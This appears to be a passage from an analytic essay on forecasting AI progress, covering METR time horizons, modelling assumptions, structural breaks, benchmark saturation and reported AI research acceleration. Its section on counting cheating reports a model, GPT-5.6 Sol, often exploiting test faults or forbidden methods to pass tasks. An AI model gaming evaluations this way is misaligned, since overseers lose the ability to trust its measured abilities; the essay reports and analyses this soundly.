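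The choice of benchmark can change a forecast by years. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. If both horizons double every seven months, AI is three to four years further behind on the visual tasks.

The choice of success rate matters too. METR models each system's results with the formula:

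chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

The time horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is low, success falls slowly and the two horizons are far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon was about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tested how much other modelling choices would change such results. The table shows the effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time.

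| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because improving Opus 4.6's record shortens its 50% time horizon. The system sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to test that prediction. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% time horizon and nearly doubles the 80% one. Removing them was only a demonstration, but replacing the curve with reasonable alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% time horizons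 by up to 35%.

The task lengths are also rough. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates how long the task would take, and about a fifth of these estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. A contributor to HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the data listed 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, and those tasks matter most in measuring the best systems. METR adjusts for these errors, but the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

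Most of these changes lower the newest systems' time horizons and hardly affect older ones, so they also change the slope. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wanted to know when the best time horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours. The best time horizon had been about 50 minutes a year earlier. The forecaster could use the growth over that year or the long-run doubling time of seven months, and could start from the highest or the lowest figure in the table.

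| Growth rate | Starting from 11 h 59 min | Starting from 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|
| Past year only | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| One doubling every seven months | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |

All four forecasts use the same system's results on the same tasks, but they differ by up to nearly two years. The forecast based on the shortest period is the hardest to defend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements are good enough to show a trend over several years but too noisy for shorter periods. The error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the systems came out 15 months apart and the later one was clearly better.

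Using only record-setting systems adds a bias similar to the one that White studied, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high by chance. If five systems had the same true time horizon, and each measurement had a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, the highest of the five would be about 50% too high on average, equivalent to about four months of progress. The real bias is probably smaller, since all the systems take the same tasks, so their measurements share some errors. Including every system would avoid this problem but mix in small, cheap models that weren't built to be the best. METR also skips some releases, so the analyst doesn't fully control which systems are on the list.

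The curve chosen for future growth can matter more than all of these. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, one parameter sets how much the growth of time horizons accelerates. Kwa notes that reasonable values of this parameter move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to choose between them.

Data mining is a much smaller danger for the long-run trend than for claims about a recent acceleration or a particular arrival date. A lucky choice among models can produce a false stock-market predictor, but it can't produce a thousandfold increase in time horizon. According to Kwa, it also makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2, the oldest system, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds. Even a crude line from GPT-2 in 2019 to the 50-minute record in early 2025 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months if it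 starts at half a second and 7.2 months if it starts at three, and a line fitted to all the systems would change less.

### Training towards the benchmark

A score can also be too high because developers trained the system on the kind of task the benchmark contains, or because the benchmark's answers leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. Unlike a lucky score, a score inflated in either way won't fall back when someone repeats the test.

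New tasks can help tell these cases apart. A system that has memorized leaked answers should do worse on new tasks of the same kind, while a system that has trained on that kind of task should still do well on them but worse on different work. In either case, a forecast of the benchmark score could still be accurate. If developers keep training towards a benchmark at the same rate, its scores can stay on trend while overstating what the systems can do elsewhere.

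About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning problems. For most systems, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% time horizon by only 5% to 10%, in either direction, which is evidence against widespread contamination. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose time horizon falls by 40%. Nearly all of that fall comes from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on each, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time.

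That looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other problems that involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The RE-Bench tasks are among the longest in the collection, so removing them would lower the time horizon of any system that was good at them, even without a leak.

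A similar argument applies to the trend in 2025, when the best time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five. METR's original collection had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, so solving one or two more could raise a system's time horizon noticeably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the six lasting two to four hours. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved hacking contests or training machine-learning models, which AI companies were already trying to improve. Developers could therefore have raised their time horizons without targeting METR's tasks.

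This is a good reason to distrust the exact growth rate for 2025. It is a weaker objection to the longer trend, which covers six years, includes much shorter tasks, and appears with other curves and on other collections of tasks. The small number of tasks also can't explain why developers solved the next tasks when they did.

Kwa expects the problem to be hard to avoid. Developers now train systems by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can grade, so any benchmark with automatic grading resembles the training. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training.

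A constant overestimate would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but a growing one would make it steeper. Suppose the measured time horizon doubles every seven months for two years, while training towards the tasks goes from having no effect to doubling the measured horizon. One of the roughly 3.4 measured doublings would then come from the training, and the true doubling time would be almost ten months.

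## What happens when the relation being forecast changes?

A real trend can mislead a forecaster if the process behind it changes. A lasting change in that process is called a structural break. It can change the relation between a predictor and what it predicts. For example, the coefficient on the book-to-market ratio fell from about 1 in the first half of its data to about zero in the second. A break can also change the slope of a trend, as would happen if AI time horizons started to double every four months instead of every seven.

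Take an invented index that rises by 10 points a year up to year 4 and by 20 points a year after that:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

A straight line fitted to all seven years has a slope of 15, although the index never rose by 15 points in a single year. The line forecasts 109 for year 8 and 139 for year 10. If the index keeps rising by 20 a year, it will reach 120 and 160, so the forecast gets worse the further ahead it goes. The in-sample R² is 0.97, which doesn't reveal the poor fit. A plot of the errors would, because the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

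A line fitted only to years 4 to 7 would forecast perfectly, but only because this index has no noise. With real data, a forecaster in year 5 has seen one fast year and can't tell whether it is a new trend or luck.

### Breaks in stock-return models

Paye and Timmermann (2006), in *Instability of Return Prediction Models*, tested whether the coefficients on four common predictors had stayed constant: the dividend yield, the short-term interest rate, the gap between long- and short-term rates, and the gap between the yields of risky and safe bonds. They used stock indices from several countries and found that the coefficients had changed in the great majority. These breaks came at different times in different countries, so no single world event explains them. In most countries, returns were less predictable after the latest break than before it.

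This fits the late failures that Welch and Goyal found, but it doesn't explain what changed. In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) proposed that the normal level of the dividend-price ratio had shifted, while the effect of departures from that level had stayed the same.

Suppose a regression forecasts an equity premium of 5% when the dividend yield is at its long-run average, and 3 percentage points less for each point the yield is below that average. The average has been 4% and the yield is now 2%, so the forecast is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1%. But if the long-run average has also fallen to 2%, the yield is at its average and the forecast should be 5%. The relation between the premium and the yield's distance from its average hasn't changed, but a regression that still uses the old average will forecast negative premiums year after year.

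Something like this may have happened in the 1990s. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh allowed for one shift in the ratio's average, they estimated that it occurred in 1991. Welch and Goyal's monthly regression began to forecast a negative premium in January 1992. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh allowed for two shifts, they estimated the dates as 1954 and 1994. They then measured the ratio relative to its average in each period. This adjusted ratio predicted returns significantly in-sample, with a coefficient that stayed stable over time.

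An investor could not have made that adjustment in 1995, because the average for the period after the break is calculated partly from later years. The same kind of look-ahead information made the consumption-wealth ratio look more predictive than it was. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh used only the data available at each date, they found the predictability hard to exploit.

They attributed the difficulty more to estimating the size of each shift than to dating it. In the invented example, putting the new average at 2.5% instead of 2% changes the forecast by 1.5 percentage points, a large change when the premium is only about 5%. The ratio also moves so slowly that a few low years could mean either that its average has fallen or that it is in a long departure from an unchanged average, and these imply opposite forecasts. The ratio may therefore have contained real information all along that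 investors could interpret only years later.

### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a break can discard the older data, but that leaves fewer observations and a noisier estimate. Suppose the average of some quantity changes by an amount δ, after m years of old data and n years of new data. If each year's figure varies randomly around the average with standard deviation σ, then the expected squared errors in estimating the new average are:

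using only the new data: σ²/n

using all the data: σ²/(m + n) + [m/(m + n)]² × δ²

The second estimate has less noise but is biased toward the old average. It is still the better of the two as long as

δ² < σ² × (1/m + 1/n)

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) showed more generally that a forecaster can forecast more accurately by keeping some data from before a break, even when the break is known.

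For stock returns, old data stay useful for a surprisingly long time after the true premium changes. If the premium fell to zero after a century at Welch and Goyal's long-run average of 4.85%, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, the average of all 110 years would, ten years later, estimate the new premium with an expected squared error of about 22, against 32 for the average of the last ten years. The recent data alone would not become more accurate until the sixteenth year.

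AI time horizons are much less noisy than stock returns, relative to the size of the changes. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the horizon goes through about 1.3 more doublings a year. If each measured horizon has a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, growth measured between two readings a year apart has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. The change is therefore almost twice the standard error after one year, and a forecaster who knew that a break had occurred should stop relying on the old slope within that year.

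It is hard to know whether the relation has changed, and a forecaster who drops the old data after every unusual result will often react to noise. This can hurt accuracy badly. Welch and Goyal tested switching each year to the model with the best past record, and that strategy did much worse than the historical average.

### Eight curves for AI progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in AI progress by testing which kind of curve best predicted later results on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

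The candidate curves ranged from steady growth to growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Line with an optional break | A second slope if the data justify it | A change of pace at some date |
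| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Progress that speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

(Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. For time horizons, the single line means a constant doubling time, because the measure is already a logarithm.)

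Epoch AI used an expanding window and decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It prepared the data in four ways, including counting only record-setting models and counting only the main releases of three large developers. It also checked whether leaving out an observation would change which curve ranked first.

On three of the four measures, progress sped up relative to a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models matched those three measures best overall. Reasoning models scored higher as soon as they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than of how fast it is now.

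Epoch AI's index scores show roughly how large the break was. The best score among non-reasoning models rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. Extending that line to August 2025 gives about 141, but GPT-5, a reasoning model released that month, scored 150. After six months, the line was about nine points too low, which is roughly a year's progress at the old rate.

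WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't been training their models for such restricted conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones in training. If this explains the difference, the break may apply only to work that is easy to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could also have missed a real break.

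### Could anyone have drawn the split in advance?

The winning curve benefits from hindsight, which an expanding window doesn't remove. Epoch AI estimated the curve's coefficients from past data at each step, but it chose the two categories in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had changed the trend. The time-horizon test started in January 2024 and the capability-index test in June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. A forecaster in June had no reasoning models to fit a line to and little reason to think this distinction would matter more than many others.

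Even the label used to divide the models depends partly on hindsight. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers gave models more computing power for answering, used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and had models write out their reasoning. A forecaster who expected only one of these changes to matter might have divided the models differently.

Other curves in the test needed no such knowledge. A forecaster could have used a quadratic or an exponential in 2023. The line with an optional break is also fair, because its break is estimated from the data, though it can only respond after a break has happened. These curves did well enough on some measures to show that the acceleration was forecastable in principle. But a forecaster would have needed a reason to pick one of them, and the evidence available then weighed against doing so. In March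 2025, according to METR, a constant doubling time fitted the time horizons since 2019 much better than a hyperbolic curve did.

By early 2025 the split was easier to see. The FrontierMath forecasts in AI Digest's survey rose within weeks of the announcement of o3, another reasoning model, but they rose too far. Fitting a separate line would have taken longer, because Epoch AI wanted at least four or five data points for each curve.

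The test also covers very little time. For time horizons, which had the earliest starting date, it runs for about 27 months, enough for only four six-month forecasts that don't overlap. All four concern the same break. The results are good evidence that a break occurred around the arrival of reasoning models, but they provide little evidence about which curve would forecast best through the next one.

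### METR's shrinking doubling time

METR's own estimates of the doubling time fell over the same period, from about seven months in March 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) to about four months by early 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues). The last column of the table shows when the record would reach a working month (167 hours) if it grew from 50 minutes in February 2025 at each rate.

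| Estimate from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | August 2029 |
| Early 2026 | 4 months | 8 times | September 2027 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | June 2027 |

Both later estimates fall before the range Kwa and colleagues gave, which began in late 2028. That range allowed for uncertainty about the past trend but was too narrow to cover a change of this size.

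The headline figure changed more than the pace of AI progress did, because the estimates cover different periods. The seven-month estimate averages over six years, while the later ones give more weight to recent systems. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (about 4.4 months) so far in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at 2025 could therefore have been close to METR's early-2026 estimate half a year sooner, though with only a few systems as evidence.

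METR also enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but the 135-day figure came from the old set, so the new tasks can't be the main cause of the faster trend. Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain it either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and the available data couldn't show whether this biased the slope.

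The time-horizon scale could also make the trend appear to break. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with length below and above that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

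If AI ability improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would grow quickly through the easy stretch and slow down afterwards. This could explain some of the fast growth before 2025, but not the fast growth since, because the record was already around 50 minutes in early 2025, beyond the easy stretch. Fithian's result therefore makes the later growth look more impressive.

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 shows how hard it was to use this information at the time. At a four-month doubling time, the starting horizon of about five hours would have grown to about 40 hours in a year, her 80th percentile. Her range included the new trend, but she gave most of the weight to the old one.

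### Old scores and weaker models

Two related problems in AI evaluation show more directly how evidence becomes outdated, though neither involves forecasting what future systems can do.

In the first, the AI model stays the same and the questions get newer. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, collected 12 sets of dated questions, including news, patents, legal citations and software vulnerabilities, and gave them to 19 openly available models. They used each model's scores on questions from past years to predict its score on the next year's questions. The baseline was the average of all past scores, the same baseline that most of Welch and Goyal's predictors failed to beat.

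Here, repeating the latest score easily beat the baseline, reducing the average error in annual forecasts by about a third. If errors of all sizes shrank in that proportion, the out-of-sample R² would be about 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56. The reduction was about a fifth for monthly forecasts, and 45% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

The latest score did better because performance drifts up or down as the material changes. GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news articles but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers. Errors also grew steadily as the scores got older. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used past tests to choose between a model trained on all the data up to a given date and one trained on only the last five years of it. When they used the latest annual test, they chose the model that would do better the next year 97% of the time.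 On general web text, when they used a test from five years earlier, they chose it 51% of the time, about chance.

These results are useful to a company that wants to know how its current model will handle next year's documents, but they don't show that the latest record score is a good forecast of the next one. Their lesson about baselines still applies. When a quantity drifts, the average of its whole history is easy to beat, and a method that beats it may still forecast worse than the latest value does.

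In the second problem, the questions stay the same and the models change. Running a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers try to predict a model's full score from its answers to a few of the questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate one another. They then fit a regression to the results of models that have already taken the whole test. With 30 of these models and 5% of the questions, their method had smaller errors than earlier methods.

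The regression depends on new models resembling the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. The methods worked well for models similar to those already tested and much worse for models that scored higher than any of them. For the stronger models, no existing method consistently beat the average score on a random sample of questions.

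Suppose, as an extreme case, that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the older models can answer only the easiest 400. The questions that best separate these models all come from those 400, and a much stronger model may answer every one of them correctly. Its result then gives no information about the other 600. If the stronger model can answer 700 of the 1,000, a random sample of 50 questions would usually put its score within about 13 percentage points of 70%. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on what weaker models could do.

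This kind of method fills in missing scores for an existing model that has answered some of the questions. It can't predict a model's score before the model is built. But it fails for the same reason that a stock-market regression can fail after a break, because it applies a learned relation in conditions where the relation no longer holds, while the simple baseline doesn't use that relation. Leading AI systems are usually stronger than all earlier ones, so forecasters who rely on relations between scores face this problem with every new record.

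### A possible break at Anthropic

Another break may already be under way because AI systems are speeding up AI research. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR studied this speedup at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

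The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

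The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would mean that some of the acceleration isn't real. The comparison period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, so it mixes two different rates of progress.

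The forecast for next year depends on whether the slope changed or the level jumped once. If a year of progress at the old rate is one unit, Anthropic's models improved by 1.9 units in the past year. Next year should bring another 1.9 units if the slope has changed, but only one if a single advance added 0.9 units to progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. He writes that including models Anthropic hadn't released makes a change of slope more convincing and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those extra points favor a new slope but don't establish it, because they come from only a few models over a few months.

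METR's report was the biggest single reason for a large change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August 2026, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's figures that the speedup had reached that level. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

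Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the project's model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

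The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely on recent data about AI research and automation, much of it from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last method also shows how much a single reading can matter. Requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May 2026 delayed the predicted arrival, because it ruled out many of the fastest runs. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their earlier model's forecast had been so far off and came to no firm conclusion. Their new forecast depends heavily on a break that the earlier one gave too little weight.

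### Reasons for a slowdown

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the faster pace might be hard to sustain. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms account for half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If they account for two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times.

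Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the initial requirement was four to nine times as much labor. She thinks it may now be about ten times as much, since researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate, though both numbers are rough.

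A constant tenfold boost wouldn't keep progress at double speed, because the problems get harder and the pace would drift back toward the old one. Cotra expects the boost to keep growing as AI improves, and a naive extension of her argument leads to superintelligence within about a year. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

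Computing power could become a tighter limit as well. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would stop AI from speeding up research. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, when researchers have many more ideas than they can test. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips, so better software alone can't speed them up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

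Some of the faster progress from reasoning models could also be temporary. While reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase spending on it fiftyfold by moving money from elsewhere in the budget. Once it takes half the budget, that spending can only double before further growth requires a larger budget. Progress that came from the rapid increase would then slow, even if reinforcement learning worked as well as before.

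Past scores can't show when this will happen. METR considered fitting its time horizons with a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. But it found no sign of leveling off from which to estimate the ceiling, so small changes in the data would have moved the estimate enormously. If growth went back to seven-month doublings tomorrow, and each horizon still had a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, the shortfall from the faster trend would take more than ten months to reach twice the noise. METR's measurements above 16 hours are less reliable than that, so a slowdown could take longer to detect than the speed-up did.

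## What happens to a forecast when its benchmark saturates or is replaced?

Economists calculate the stock market's return the same way every year, so a forecast from 1990 and one from 2020 concern the same quantity. An AI benchmark often lasts only a few years before the best systems come close to its ceiling and evaluators revise it or move on to harder tests. A forecast can then miss, or become impossible to check, even if AI has improved as the forecaster expected.

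### Steady progress, shrinking gains

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a steady improvement in ability produces an S-shaped curve of scores. The usual formula is logistic:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose the difficulty is 0 and the best system's ability rises by one unit a year:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points |
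|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

From the scores alone, progress appears to speed up until year 4 and almost stop by year 8. A straight line through years 3 to 5 forecasts 96% for year 6 and an impossible 119% for year 7. A line through years 1 and 2 forecasts 33% for year 5, but the actual score is 73%.

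Small errors in a score also matter more near the ceiling. One percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units of ability at a score of 50%, but to more than half a unit at 98%, which is over six months of progress in this example. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark can only separate systems that are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and that systems soon improve past that range.

An S-curve helps only if the forecaster knows where the ceiling is, and it isn't always at 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on which AI systems beat forecasters' 2021 predictions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those results would have passed 100% within about a year, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system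 can't get much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, so there might never be an official score to check a 2026 forecast against.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test. A later system can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics, so a forecast that the best score will be above 95% in 2027 would almost certainly come true but would be useless for predicting further progress.

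### When systems solve the longest tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation affects it differently. METR can locate the 50% point only if the system fails enough of the tasks. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving METR with little evidence for an upper limit on the model's time horizon.

METR calculates its 95% intervals by redrawing the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve to each draw. When the results depend on a few long tasks, a draw that omits two or three failures can move the 50% point a long way. The last column below shows the ratio of each interval's upper bound to its lower bound.

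| System | Time horizon | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

(The first three rows use the figures METR published in January 2026.)

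Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but its measurement isn't necessarily better, because METR gave 16 hours only as a minimum. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on the same day in May 2026 that it warned about figures above 16 hours. According to Lee, the hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the upper limits of 55 and 66 hours come from extending a curve beyond all the data.

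METR had timed people on only five of the collection's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. By Cotra's account, Opus 4.6 solved 14 long software tasks at least once but only four of them reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Becker's starting figure of 14.5 hours is higher than 12 hours probably because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

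A measurement this imprecise makes forecasts hard to score. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. It also contains Cotra's whole range for the end of 2026, 15 to 40 hours, so an equally wide interval in December could be consistent with both a 15-hour and a 40-hour forecast.

### How to count cheating

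In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on a scoring rule. The system often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
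|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the system could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

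A forecast that AI would not reach a working month (167 hours) before 2027 would look safe under the first rule and wrong under the third. The second rule would not show whether the forecast was right, because its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers reliable. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading systems, based partly on scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is sensible for judging how dangerous a system might be. But if evaluators use the trend to decide which measurements to believe, those measurements are not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

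### METR's successive task sets

Adding longer tasks, the obvious remedy, is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the total to at least $32,000, if it could find programmers with that much time. Other benchmarks are getting more expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000 to make.

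METR has replaced its task set twice. For the January 2026 version, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53, kept 102 as they were, and added 73 new ones.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
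| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

The second set measured strong systems better. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the change also altered the past trend that forecasters had been extending. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the first set (four doublings) and 59 times on the second (almost six), although neither system had changed.

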